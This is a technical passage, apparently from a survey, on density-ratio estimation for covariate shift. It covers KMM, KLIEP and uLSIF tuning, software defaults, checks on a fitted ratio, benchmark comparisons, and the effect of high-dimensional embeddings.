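The sum over deployment inputs averages the predictions, and the weighted sum corrects their errors. Suppose ŵ gives C a weight of 7 instead of 5, and f̂ predicts C's loss as 0.5 instead of 0.6, with everything else correct. The true deployment loss is 0.38. The weights alone give an estimate of 0.50, and the predictions alone give 0.33. The combined estimate is 0.33 + 0.1 × 7 × 0.1 = 0.40. Its error of 0.02 is C's training share times the weight error times the prediction error, or 0.1 × 2 × 0.1. The error would be zero if either ŵ or f̂ were exactly right.

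Lam and colleagues use this formula with KMM weights. The table compares the rate they prove with those of Yu and Szepesvári, giving each rate as an exponent of 1/n.

| θ | KMM | Regression alone | KMM on the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The improvement is largest for irregular regression functions. The penalty needed to achieve it depends on the unknown θ, but a penalty of 1/N still matches KMM's rate.

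Kato and colleagues apply the same idea to training a simple model g. They minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)[(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² − (f̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²] + (1/m) Σⱼ (f̂(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))²,

with cross-fitting for both ŵ and f̂. Both estimates must be consistent, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than N^(−1/2). Two errors of order N^(−0.3) are enough, although neither would be on its own. The coefficients of g then converge at rate n^(−1/2) and are approximately normal.

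That theorem assumes that g is correctly specified, which is the case where Shimodaira showed that weighting is unnecessary. Kato and colleagues also propose a version that uses g itself in place of f̂, and claim the same rate even when g is misspecified, assuming only that the ratio estimate is consistent. The product argument doesn't support this claim, because the prediction error of a misspecified g never vanishes and the product therefore shrinks only as fast as the ratio's error.

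In their simulations, the correction does help when g is wrong. They fitted a linear model to a quadratic relation, with 1,000 training and 500 deployment examples and uLSIF weights. With independent inputs, the mean squared error was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with weights and 3.1 with the doubly debiased method. But kernel regression, a flexible model of the kind that can serve as f̂, had an error of only 1.03, close to the noise variance of 1. The correction is therefore useful mainly when the final model has to be simple, for example so that people can interpret its coefficients.

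## Choosing kernel widths, regularization and other settings

The penalties that achieve the best convergence rates depend on the smoothness of the true ratio, which nobody knows in advance, so we have to choose the settings from the data. KMM, KLIEP and uLSIF need a kernel width, uLSIF also needs a penalty, and a domain classifier needs a model form and regularization.

### Why the final model's error is a poor guide

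Training the final model with several sets of weights and keeping the set with the lowest validation error can select the wrong set if the validation examples come from the training distribution. Suppose that unweighted training gives the earlier model, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in the three cells, and that training with good weights gives losses of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. The second model has a lower loss in deployment, 0.265 against 0.38, but a higher loss on the validation examples, 0.225 against 0.18.

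Weighting the validation examples would fix this only if we already had the right weights. If we score each model with the weights that trained it, the unweighted model gets 0.18 and the better one 0.265, so we again choose the unweighted model. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues conclude that a ratio estimator's settings must be chosen by how well it fits the ratio, which involves only inputs. Once the weights are fixed, weighted cross-validation is still the right way to tune the final model, and they used it for that in their experiments.

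### Held-out scores for a fitted ratio

KLIEP, least squares and logistic regression each minimize a loss that we can estimate from the two samples, so we can compute that loss on held-out inputs. The table shows what the three scores would be for three sets of weights if we had unlimited held-out data.

| Weights for A, B, C | Average log ŵ over deployment (higher is better) | Least-squares J (lower is better) | Classifier log loss (lower is better) |
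|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1, 5 (correct) | 0.585 | −1.433 | 0.568 |
| 1/3, 2, 2 (B and C merged) | 0.335 | −0.833 | 0.607 |
| 1, 1, 1 (uniform) | 0 | −0.500 | 0.693 |

All three scores rank the weights correctly, but they differ in how much they improve when the weights separate C from B. This separation accounts for 64% of the total improvement in J, 43% of the improvement in KLIEP's score and 31% of the improvement in log loss. With a small held-out sample, log loss is therefore more likely to miss an error in the large weights. J needs only the values of ŵ at held-out inputs, so we can use it to compare any methods that return a function, such as a classifier and KLIEP. However, a few very large weights can dominate its squared term.

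For KLIEP, Sugiyama and colleagues use likelihood cross-validation:

1. Split the deployment inputs into five parts.
2. For each candidate width, fit KLIEP to four of the parts and all the training inputs.
3. Average log ŵ over the part left out, and repeat for the other parts.
4. Keep the width with the highest average score and refit on all the data.

(Their text says in one place to minimize this score, but their pseudocode and the R package densityratio (2025) maximize it.) The training inputs are not split, because they are usually the scarcer sample. Kernels that are too narrow score badly, since a single estimate of 10⁻⁶ lowers the average over 200 held-out inputs by 0.07.

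Cross-validation for LSIF splits both samples, because J contains an average over each. Kanamori and colleagues also derived an information criterion, which adds a correction for overfitting to the value of J on the fitted data. For the three cells with 100 training examples and no penalty, the correction is about 0.23 with separate weights and 0.02 with B and C merged. Separate weights still have the lower, and therefore better, criterion value, at −1.20 against −0.81. The criterion needs only one fit per setting, but its accuracy is guaranteed only in large samples, so Kanamori and colleagues expect cross-validation to be more accurate in finite ones.

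Ordinary cross-validation works for a domain classifier because we know which sample each input came from. In the earlier example of three classifiers with the same AUC, the correct one has a log loss of 0.57, while the cautious and overconfident ones both have 0.63.

### The exact leave-one-out score for uLSIF

Leave-one-out cross-validation refits the model once for each input held out, which is usually expensive. For uLSIF, a matrix identity gives the exact result without refitting. Kanamori and colleagues hold out one training input xᵢ and one deployment input zᵢ at a time and compute

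(1/n) Σᵢ [½ŵ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)² − ŵ₋ᵢ(zᵢ)],

where ŵ₋ᵢ is the fit without that pair. If there are more deployment inputs than training inputs, the surplus stays in every fit.

Let φ be the list of bump heights at xᵢ. Removing xᵢ takes one term out of the average that defines H. After we multiply the equations by (n − 1)/n, the matrix to invert is A − φφᵀ/n, where A = H + λ((n − 1)/n)I. The Sherman–Woodbury–Morrison identity gives

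(A − φφᵀ/n)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹φφᵀA⁻¹ / (n − φᵀA⁻¹φ).

We therefore invert A once and correct the inverse for each i. Removing zᵢ changes only the vector h, which we update with a subtraction and a rescaling.

In the three-cell example with 100 inputs in each sample and λ = 0, A is 0.1 for cell C, so its inverse is 10. Removing one training input from C changes the inverse to 10 + 100/(100 − 10) = 11.11. If the held-out deployment input is also from C, the right side of the equation is 0.49, and C's weight becomes 0.49 × 11.11 = 5.44. Counting the remaining inputs gives the same weight, (49/99)/(9/99) = 5.44.

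With 1,000 training inputs and 200 combinations of kernel width and penalty, direct leave-one-out cross-validation would take 200,000 fits. The identity reduces the computation to on the order of 200 fits. LSIF can't use this shortcut because of its constraints.

### Kernel mean matching and the median rule

The original KMM gives no weights for new inputs, so we can't score it on held-out data. We also can't choose the kernel width by minimizing the distance between the mean vectors, because the width changes how that distance is measured. With an extremely wide kernel, all inputs look alike, so any weights that average one bring the distance close to zero.

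Most users therefore set the width to the median distance between inputs. Half of all pairs then have a similarity above 0.61, so the kernel treats inputs neither as all identical nor as all unrelated. Kanamori and colleagues say the rule could be useful in some cases but see no strong justification for it. The rule depends on how spread out the inputs are, not on how quickly the ratio changes. In the Gaussian example, the median distance between training inputs is 0.95 in one dimension and 6.2 in twenty, even though the ratio is exp(x₁ − 1/2) in both cases.

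With KMM's customary settings, B = 1000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n, the average weight of 100 examples can range from 0.1 to 1.9. The weights then sum to at most 190, so none can reach the cap B, and the same is true for any sample of fewer than about 510 examples. The tolerance ε also grows with the sample size, when it should shrink. With 10,000 examples it allows averages from 0.01 to 1.99, although the average of the true weights in the three cells would typically be within about 0.014 of one.

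With these settings, KMM weights all training examples equally when the kernel is too narrow. Each training input is similar only to itself, so K is close to the identity matrix, and κ is close to zero because no deployment input is near enough to count. KMM then minimizes the sum of squared weights subject to an average of at least 0.1, which gives every example a weight of 0.1. Sugiyama and colleagues saw this with inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a kernel width of 0.01, where KMM's average error on nine datasets equaled that of the unweighted model.

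Cross-validation works for the version of KMM that fits a sum of kernels. The source file *R/kmm.R* in densityratio uses this version, without B or ε, and keeps the width with the lowest held-out loss.

Versions of KMM described as adaptive may adapt something other than the kernel width. *Adaptive Matching of Kernel Means* (Cheng and You, 2020) adapts the choice of deployment inputs, to save computation. The method draws a random subset of these inputs, finds the deployment inputs most similar to that subset, and matches the training data to them. It repeats this several times and combines the results. This selection favors the densest part of the deployment distribution. In the three-cell example, it would usually keep only inputs from C, giving A and B no weight. Cheng and You also tested an existing method that adapts the kernel using each input's five nearest neighbors. Its results were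 close to those of standard KMM in most of their comparisons.

### The balancing principle

Cross-validation usually works well for density ratios, but it has not been proven to adapt to the unknown smoothness of the ratio. Zellinger, Kindermann and Pereverzyev (2023), in *Adaptive Learning of Density Ratios in RKHS*, prove that the balancing principle, also called the Lepskii principle, does adapt when used to choose the penalty λ.

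A larger λ increases the bias of the estimate and reduces its noise. The total error is close to its minimum where bias and noise are equal. We can't calculate the bias without knowing the smoothness of the ratio, but we can estimate the noise. As long as λ is below the balance point, bias is smaller than noise, so two fits in that range should differ by no more than noise can explain. The method therefore fits the ratio with a series of increasing values of λ and compares each fit with all the fits at smaller values. It keeps the largest λ whose fit differs from each of those by no more than the noise allowance.

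In the three-cell example, we can fit uLSIF with penalties λ of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If the samples match the true shares, the squared differences between the fit with λ = 0.001 and the fits with λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are 0.017, 0.63 and 2.2. The noise in the fit with λ = 0.001, measured the same way, is about 0.26 with 100 inputs in each sample and is inversely proportional to the sample size. If we allow differences of up to four times the noise, the method picks λ = 0.1 with 100 inputs, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.001 with 10,000.

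The allowance matters a lot in small samples. With 100 inputs, the mean squared error would be about 0.21 for λ = 0.01 and 0.67 for λ = 0.1. Setting the allowance equal to the noise would have led to choosing λ = 0.01.

Zellinger and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method converges at the same rate as if the smoothness were known. The result covers kernel least squares, logistic regression and other losses, but it can require a great deal of data. For kernel least squares with λ = 0.01 and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, one condition alone requires more than 11 million inputs.

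They found the theoretical allowance too rough for ordinary sample sizes and replaced it with one calculated from the fitted model. They tested two losses on a one-dimensional Gaussian example, with 3, 10 or 100 inputs in each sample. The method chose the best penalty in two of the six cases and the second best in the other four. This is encouraging, but the test is very small and doesn't compare the method with cross-validation.

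### Combining candidates instead of choosing one

We can also keep every candidate. Nguyen, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *General regularization in covariate shift adaptation*, describe a method that trains a final predictor fₖ for each setting tried, and then uses the combination Σₖ cₖfₖ. The best coefficients for squared error in deployment solve Gc = g, where

Gₖₗ = E_q[fₖ(x)fₗ(x)] and gₖ = E_q[fₖ(x)y] = E_p[w(x)fₖ(x)y].

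We can estimate G from unlabeled deployment inputs. But g depends on the outputs y, which we have only for training examples, so estimating it requires the density ratio. Combining the candidates therefore still requires one good set of weights.

Suppose the true outputs in A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. One predictor gives 1, 2 and 2, and the other gives 1, 2 and 4. With the correct weights, both coefficients are 0.5 and the combination matches all three outputs. If C's weight is 4.5 instead of 5, the coefficients become 0.65 and 0.35, and the prediction in C falls to 2.7. With uniform weights, the coefficients are 2.27 and −0.99, and the prediction in C is 0.6, worse than either predictor alone. Also estimating G from the weighted training data would avoid the error in this example, because the combination can fit all three cells exactly.

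*Towards regularized learning from functional data with covariate shift* (2026) extends the approach to infinite-dimensional outputs, such as whole curves. The motivation is that careful tuning of kernels and penalties takes a lot of computation.

### Defaults in current software

The R package densityratio and the Python package skada differ most in how much they tune automatically. *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation* (Volker, 2026) documents version 0.2.3 of densityratio.

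| Package and method | Tuned by default | Other defaults |
|---|---|---|
| densityratio, uLSIF | 10 widths and 20 penalties from 0.001 to 1,000, by leave-one-out | Up to 200 centers |
| densityratio, KLIEP | 10 widths, by five-fold cross-validation | Up to 200 centers |
| densityratio, KMM | 10 widths, by five-fold cross-validation | Up to 200 centers; weights may be negative |
| skada, KLIEP | Width, but only if the user supplies several values | 100 centers |
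| skada, KMM | Nothing | B = 1000, ε = (√n − 1)/√n |
| skada, domain classifier | Nothing | Logistic regression |

With skada's defaults, KMM uses an untuned kernel width and constraints that barely restrict the weights. skada sets the width through gamma, which equals 1/(2σ²) for a Gaussian kernel, so a larger gamma means a narrower kernel.

The densityratio package takes the deployment sample first, and reversing the order estimates 1/w instead of w. The candidate widths are quantiles of the distances between inputs, from the 5th to the 95th percentile for uLSIF and from the 25th to the 75th for KLIEP and KMM, so cross-validation searches a range that includes the median rule's width. The package also standardizes every variable using its mean and standard deviation in the deployment sample, so a variable that varies ten times as much in training as in deployment will have a large influence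 on the distances between training inputs.

Automatic tuning still needs checking. The introductory guide to densityratio compares 341 children whose mothers finished high school with 93 whose mothers did not. In its KLIEP example, cross-validation selects the narrowest of 20 widths, so a narrower one might have scored better. Users should extend the range whenever the chosen value is at either end. In the guide's uLSIF example, 23 of the estimated ratios are negative. The plotting function replaces them with 0.01, but anyone using the estimates as training weights has to deal with them separately.

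### Checking a fitted ratio

Cross-validation picks the best of the candidates, but all of them may be poor. A correct ratio satisfies E_p[w(x)g(x)] = E_q[g(x)] for any function g whose averages exist, so any such g can be used to check an estimated ratio.

The simplest choice is g = 1, for which the weights should average one over the training inputs. The average of n correct weights typically differs from one by their standard deviation divided by √n, or 0.14 for the three cells with 100 examples. The average of 0.65 from uLSIF at λ = 0.1 is well outside that range. KLIEP forces the average to be one on the inputs it was fitted to, so its weights can be checked this way only on other training inputs.

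Weights can pass this check and still be wrong. With B and C merged, the weights 1/3, 2 and 2 average one but give C only 20% of the total weight, although half of the deployment inputs fall there. Comparing weighted training means with deployment means, feature by feature, would reveal the error if some feature distinguishes C from B. It helps to include squares and products of features, and features the estimator did not use. Log-linear KLIEP matches the means of its own features by construction, so a good match on those features is only weak evidence that the ratio is right.

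The estimated ratio is another useful choice of g. For the true weights in the three cells, the mean squared weight over training and the mean weight over deployment are both 2.87. For uLSIF with λ = 0.1 they are 0.84 and 1.53, so the penalty has shrunk the weights substantially. If some deployment inputs have far larger estimated ratios than any training input, the training data probably contain little or nothing like them. The histograms in densityratio show the estimates for both samples.

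The package's permutation test shuffles the inputs between the two samples to test whether their distributions differ. A small p-value is therefore evidence of a shift, but not evidence that the estimated ratio is accurate.

The effective sample size indicates how much precision is lost by weighting, but a higher value doesn't mean the weights are more accurate. It is 35 per 100 examples for the correct weights, 60 for the merged ones and 100 for uniform weights. If the other checks are satisfactory and the effective sample size is still very low, the shift is severe, and further tuning of the kernel width won't help. The remaining options are to collect more training data where the weights are large, or to accept some bias by capping the weights or using a relative ratio.

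## Measured comparisons on synthetic and tabular data

Sugiyama and colleagues, who developed KLIEP, ran the best-known comparison of these estimators in 2007. Kanamori and colleagues, who developed uLSIF, extended it in 2009 by adding their method and changing how some of the others were tuned. The comparison includes a Gaussian test where the true ratio is known and a prediction test on nine benchmark datasets.

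### The Gaussian test

This test uses the Gaussian example in d dimensions, where only the mean of the first coordinate shifts, from 0 to 1. Each run drew 100 training and 1,000 deployment inputs, with 100 runs for every d from 1 to 20. The normalized error compares each example's share of the total estimated weight with its share of the total true weight:

(1/n) Σᵢ (ŵᵢ/Σₗŵₗ − wᵢ/Σₗwₗ)².

Dividing the weights by their totals removes any error in scale. The resulting shares are around 1/100, so the errors are tiny numbers. Uniform weights would score about 0.00017.

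The plug-in method's error rose sharply with d, but logistic regression, KLIEP and uLSIF, all tuned by cross-validation, tended to have much smaller errors. KMM with the median width did poorly, which Kanamori and colleagues attribute to the width. When they fixed d at 10 and increased the training sample from 50 to 150, every method's error tended to fall, and the three tuned direct methods still had much smaller errors than the others.

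The test is easier than its twenty dimensions suggest, because the ratio depends on only one coordinate. Logistic regression can also do better than the test shows, because here it used Gaussian kernels as features instead of the inputs themselves.

### Nine datasets with an artificial shift

The prediction test used five regression and four classification datasets with 7 to 21 features, each scaled between 0 and 1. In each run, the researchers picked one feature at random and accepted a candidate deployment example with probability min(1, 4x²), where x is that feature's value. They accepted 500 deployment examples this way and drew 100 training examples uniformly from the rest. They trained a weighted least-squares model with 50 Gaussian kernels, tuned by weighted cross-validation.

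The table shows the 2009 deployment errors, averaged over 100 runs and divided by the unweighted model's error.

| Dataset | Plug-in | KMM, median width | Logistic | KLIEP | uLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin-8fh | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| kin-8fm | 1.12 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| kin-8nh | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| kin-8nm | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| abalone | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
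| image | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| ringnorm | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| twonorm | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| waveform | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Average | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Relative computing time | 0.82 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 2.23 | 1.00 |

KLIEP and uLSIF were the only methods that beat no weighting on average, and uLSIF took less than half as long as KLIEP. But the averages depend heavily on the four kin datasets, which all come from simulations of the same kind of robot arm. On those four, logistic regression averages 1.23 and KMM 1.45. On the other five, the methods are nearly equal, averaging 0.93 for uLSIF, 0.94 for KLIEP, 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.96 for KMM.

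The results also varied a lot from run to run. The standard deviations average between 0.35 and 0.40, so a mean over 100 runs typically has a standard error of almost 0.04. On abalone, KLIEP's 0.94 has a standard deviation of 0.67, so its advantage over no weighting could easily be chance. The overall gap of 0.02 between KLIEP and uLSIF is too small to rank them.

The shift was mild as well as artificial. If the chosen feature were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true ratio would never exceed 1.5, and 100 training examples would have an effective sample size of about 74, compared with 35 in the three-cell example. A test like this provides little evidence about shifts where a few examples should carry most of the weight.

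The two papers also do not count as separate evidence. Their results for KLIEP and the plug-in method on the nine datasets are identical, so the 2009 table either reuses the earlier runs or reproduces them exactly. The developers of the two winning methods ran both tests.

### How much depended on tuning

In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues tried ten kernel widths for KMM and published results for three. The average error was 1.00 with a width of 0.01, 0.98 with 0.3 and 1.20 with 1. At a width of 0.01, the weights are practically uniform. On kin-8fm alone, the error was 0.98 with a width of 0.3 and 1.95 with 1.

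If we take the best of the three published widths for each dataset, KMM averages 0.95, level with KLIEP. Choosing those widths in practice would require deployment labels, but the result suggests that KMM lost mainly because it had no reliable way to choose its width, and much less because matching means is a bad way to compute weights.

KLIEP estimated the ratio significantly better than logistic regression in the 2007 Gaussian test, but in 2009 logistic regression was among the most accurate methods. Kanamori and colleagues explain that the earlier version of logistic regression had no penalty on its coefficients and that adding one tended to improve its ratio estimates. On the nine datasets, however, logistic regression's average prediction error was 1.06 without the penalty and 1.07 with it.

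Tuning also affects the timings. With a grid of nine widths and nine penalties for each method, uLSIF was about five times as fast as logistic regression in the Gaussian test, largely because of its closed-form solution and leave-one-out score.

### Nearest-neighbor weighting

*Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (Loog, 2021; first presented in 2012) proposed a method with nothing to tune. The method assigns each deployment input to its nearest training input, then weights each training example by the number of inputs assigned to it.

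In the three-cell example with 100 training and 1,000 deployment inputs, cell C has ten training examples and 500 deployment inputs, an average of 50 per training example. The averages in A and B are 3.3 and 10. Dividing all three averages by 10, the ratio of deployment to training sample size, gives the true weights of 1/3, 1 and 5 for A, B and C.

Individual counts are noisier than these averages because some training inputs happen to have more empty space around them than others. In one dimension with no shift, this alone would reduce the effective sample size of 100 examples to about 67, even with unlimited deployment data. Many training examples may also get a weight of zero. Loog therefore recommends adding one to every count, which mixes in some uniform weighting. This lowers C's rescaled weight from 5 to 4.6 with 1,000 deployment inputs, and to 3 with 100.

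Loog compared both versions with KLIEP, uLSIF and the plug-in method on 14 classification datasets. For the training data, Loog thinned the distribution by a factor of about five in two opposite quadrants of the first two principal components. Testing linear and quadratic discriminant analysis at two training set sizes gave 56 comparisons, each averaged over 100 runs.

The smoothed version had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 29 of the 56 cases. uLSIF had the lowest error in two and was generally the worst method, although it had performed strongly in 2009. It failed outright on four datasets with small training sets and on one with larger ones, because so many weights were zero that the classifier couldn't estimate its covariance matrices. KLIEP returned no usable weights on four datasets at either training-set size.

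The plug-in method did better than its reputation suggests, achieving or tying for the lowest error in 13 comparisons. All 13 were on datasets that Loog had reduced to six dimensions or fewer, so this result is roughly consistent with the Gaussian test. On the five datasets with ten or more dimensions, one of the nearest-neighbor versions won 18 of the 20 comparisons.

The study's main weakness is that it has no unweighted baseline. Smoothing, which flattens the weights, usually lowered the error, so uniform weights might have done as well on some of these datasets.

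### Small samples and many features

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Importance Weighting Techniques in Mitigating Sample Selection Bias* (Tociu, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested KMM and KLIEP in conditions that should be difficult for them. However, the predictor was logistic regression on problems a straight boundary can't solve, which favors weighting. Tociu also tried several kernel widths and reported the best one for each experiment, so the results are closer to the methods' best possible performance than to what a user would get.

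With two features and up to 400 training examples, both methods beat the unweighted classifier over much of the range. With fewer than about 50 examples, their accuracy dropped steeply and could fall below the unweighted classifier's. Where the decline began depended on the strength of the selection bias, so 50 isn't a general threshold.

For the high-dimensional test, Tociu measured how far each method closed the accuracy gap between the unweighted classifier and one trained on unbiased data. As the number of features rose from 10 to 50, the share closed by KMM fell by 24 to 41 percentage points, depending on the type of bias, even though the datasets grew too. KLIEP closed between 0.4% and 7.7% of the gap throughout. Tociu counts KLIEP's result as evidence that high dimension doesn't necessarily harm importance weighting, but KLIEP closed so little of the gap at ten features that it had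 almost no improvement to lose.

The thesis contrasts KMM's decline with the 2007 Gaussian test, where KMM's performance tended to improve as features were added. That test measured errors in the ratio, and every added feature was irrelevant. Here the score was the predictor's accuracy, and 70% of the features carried information about the label.

### Benchmarks with realistic tuning

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tuned every method by nested cross-validation, using scores computed without deployment labels. For each dataset, they used the predictor that was most accurate on the training distribution. The table shows accuracy on a simulated two-dimensional covariate shift and on two tabular datasets.

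| Weights | Simulated | Mushrooms | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Plug-in, kernel densities | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Plug-in, normal densities | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Domain classifier | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| KLIEP | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| KMM | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Trained on deployment labels | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Most of the weighting methods made hardly any difference. Even on the simulated data, which satisfy the covariate shift assumption, the best methods gained only one percentage point. Lalou and colleagues attribute this to the predictor, a support vector machine flexible enough to fit both distributions at once. With a linear classifier, the weighting methods did significantly better than no weighting, as expected from Shimodaira's theory.

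On the real datasets, the tuning often selected nearly uniform weights, which protects users from bad weights but also explains why so many rows look alike. KMM was among the methods most sensitive to tuning, scoring up to ten percentage points lower than when it was tuned on deployment labels. The domain classifier's gain on the mushroom data comes mostly from one of the two directions of transfer, where accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.73 with a spread of 0.06. Only the plug-in method with normal densities clearly failed. It worked adequately on simulated data made of Gaussian clusters but performed very badly on tabular data.

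Results on survey data were also mixed. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) applied RuLSIF weights to classifiers that predict voting choices from unrepresentative samples, and the effect varied between models. The largest reported gain was for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, whose F1 score averaged over the parties rose from 0.089 to 0.165 in one experiment. A flexible model can sometimes benefit from weighting, although 0.165 is still a poor score.

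### Why a better ratio need not give a better prediction

Hines and Miles measured both errors in the same simulations. They reweighted observed data to estimate the average outcome under each of two interventions, with 20 covariates and 2,000 observations for fitting the ratio. One intervention gives everyone a treatment, and the other raises everyone's dose by 0.1. The final error below is the difference between the estimate made with the learned ratio and the estimate made with the true ratio. All figures are medians over 100 datasets.

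| Estimator | Treatment: ratio error | Treatment: final error | Dose: ratio error | Dose: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uLSIF | 0.705 | 0.269 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| KLIEP | 0.703 | 0.249 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Boosted trees, logistic loss | 0.539 | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| Neural network, logistic loss | 0.592 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Plug-in | not tested | not tested | 0.078 | 0.011 |

For the treatment, boosted trees had a lower ratio error than the neural network but three times its final error. For the dose, the plug-in method had the lowest final error, despite a ratio error well above the network's. The plug-in method did far worse on a third problem, where its ratio error was 16.3. Uniform weights would give a ratio error and a final error of about 0.10 for the dose, so uLSIF and KLIEP barely improved on no weighting.

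For the treatment, where some true ratios are large, replacing the logistic loss with least squares doubled the final error, to 0.244 for the trees and 0.078 for the network. Hines and Miles suspect that least squares overfits the large ratios. The choice of loss made no clear difference for the dose, where nearly all ratios are close to 1.

An estimator with a larger ratio error can have a smaller final error, because errors in the weights can cancel. In the three-cell example, suppose one estimator gets only C wrong, with a weight of 4 instead of 5. Its mean squared error is 0.1, and it estimates the deployment loss as 0.32 instead of 0.38. Another estimator's weight is 0.7 too high for A and 0.7 too low for B. Its mean squared error is 0.44, but its estimate of the loss is exactly 0.38 because the two errors offset each other for this model.

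The other reason is that flatter, less accurate weights add less noise, so they may train a better model from limited data. An accurate ratio can also reflect differences between training and deployment inputs that don't affect the loss. Suppose we add a binary feature that is unrelated to the loss and to the cells, and is present in 50% of training inputs and 90% of deployment inputs. The correct weights must account for this feature, which cuts the effective sample size of 100 examples from 35 to 21 without correcting any more bias.

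*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) encountered such features when predicting students' math scores in a different population. Two variables strongly predicted which population a student belonged to but did not predict the score. The study tried logistic-regression weights with and without these variables, trimmed the extreme weights, and estimated the weights from principal components. It concluded that under a moderate shift the added variance outweighed the reduction in bias, particularly with flexible tree-based models.

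## Estimating ratios on reduced inputs and pretrained embeddings of images and text

Weighting for features that shift without affecting the loss wastes training data, and the waste multiplies as such features are added. Images and documents have thousands of raw features, so people usually estimate the ratio on a smaller input, such as a few selected features, a projection, or an embedding (a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the original input).

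### What dimension does to the true ratio

Suppose the inputs have d independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and the mean of every coordinate shifts from 0 to 1. The true ratio is the product of d one-dimensional ratios,

w(x) = exp(Σⱼ xⱼ − d/2).

Each coordinate multiplies the mean squared weight by e, so with d coordinates it is e^d. At d = 10 this is about 22,000, so 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of 0.45. It is this low because half of the deployment inputs have coordinates that sum to more than 10, while only about eight of the 10,000 training inputs do. The effective sample size computed from the actual weights understates the problem because it cannot fall below one.

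Small shifts in many coordinates also add up. If the mean of each of d coordinates shifts by λ, the mean squared weight is e^(dλ²), as Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) derive in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. With 768 coordinates, a common embedding size, a shift of 0.1 in each reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 examples to 4.6.

They also prove that adding features never raises the effective sample size in large samples. The ratio for two groups of features is the ratio for the first group times a conditional ratio for the second. The conditional ratio averages one, so its mean square is at least one, and including it cannot lower the mean square of the full ratio.

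To connect this to accuracy, they rewrite an existing bound on the gap between the deployment loss and the weighted training loss. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound is proportional to n^(−3/8) divided by the square root of the effective fraction of the sample. If that fraction halves, keeping the bound the same therefore takes about 2.5 times as many examples. Accuracy did fall in a simulation, which an upper bound alone can't show. Maia Polo and Vicente trained decision trees on a million examples with the true weights, and the error rose with d although the output depended only on the first coordinate. Better ratio estimation could not have helped, but weights based on the first coordinate alone would have corrected the relevant shift while keeping a much larger effective fraction of the sample.

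### Nearly equal distances

High dimension also weakens Gaussian kernels, even when the ratio stays simple. With independent standard normal coordinates, the squared distance between two training inputs averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation is 1.4 times the average in one dimension but only 5% of it in 768. If we set the kernel width to the median distance in 768 dimensions, about two thirds of all pairs have kernel similarities between 0.59 and 0.62.

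If only the first of the 768 coordinates shifts by 1, the exact mean vectors of the two distributions are 0.020 apart. Even without a shift, the mean vectors of two samples of 1,000 inputs are about 0.028 apart because of sampling error, so KMM would mostly fit noise. In one dimension, the same two distances are 0.42 and 0.030, so the shift is easy to detect.

Embeddings are usually less extreme than this, because their coordinates are correlated and the distances vary more than the nominal dimension suggests.

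### When a representation is enough

Let z(x) be the reduced version of an input. The density ratio of z is the average true weight of all training inputs that share the same z, as when we merged cells B and C. Weighting by it still gives the correct deployment loss if either of these conditions holds:

- The discarded part of x has not shifted, meaning that inputs with the same z have the same distribution in training and deployment. The two ratios are then equal.
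- The model's expected loss depends on x only through z. This is true if the output depends on x only through z and the model's predictions do too. The individual weights may differ from w(x), but the differences cancel.

In general, the error in the estimated loss is the covariance between w(x) and L(x) among inputs with the same z, averaged over the training distribution.

Both conditions can fail when a representation of product reviews encodes the product but not sarcasm. Suppose the mix of products is the same in both settings, but sarcastic reviews make up 10% of training and 50% of deployment. A model has a loss of 0.1 on sincere reviews and 0.6 on sarcastic ones. The representation has the same distribution in both settings, so every weight is 1 and the estimated deployment loss is 0.15, while the true loss is 0.35. Covariate shift holds for the full text but not for the representation,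 because reviews with the same z are harder to classify in deployment.

If the model had the same loss on both kinds of review, ignoring sarcasm would do no harm. It would also raise the effective sample size of 100 examples from 36 to 100.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that the two ratios are equal when the transformation is invertible. They explain that a network's transformation of inputs into features is invertible only if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface that the network recovers, which requires a reasonably good classifier. But a good classifier gives many different photographs of cats nearly the same features, so the second condition seems a more realistic justification for using such features than invertibility.

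### Choosing what to keep

Least-squares hetero-distributional subspace search (LHSS), from Sugiyama and colleagues, looks for a projection that satisfies the first condition:

1. Start with a random projection of the inputs onto a few dimensions.
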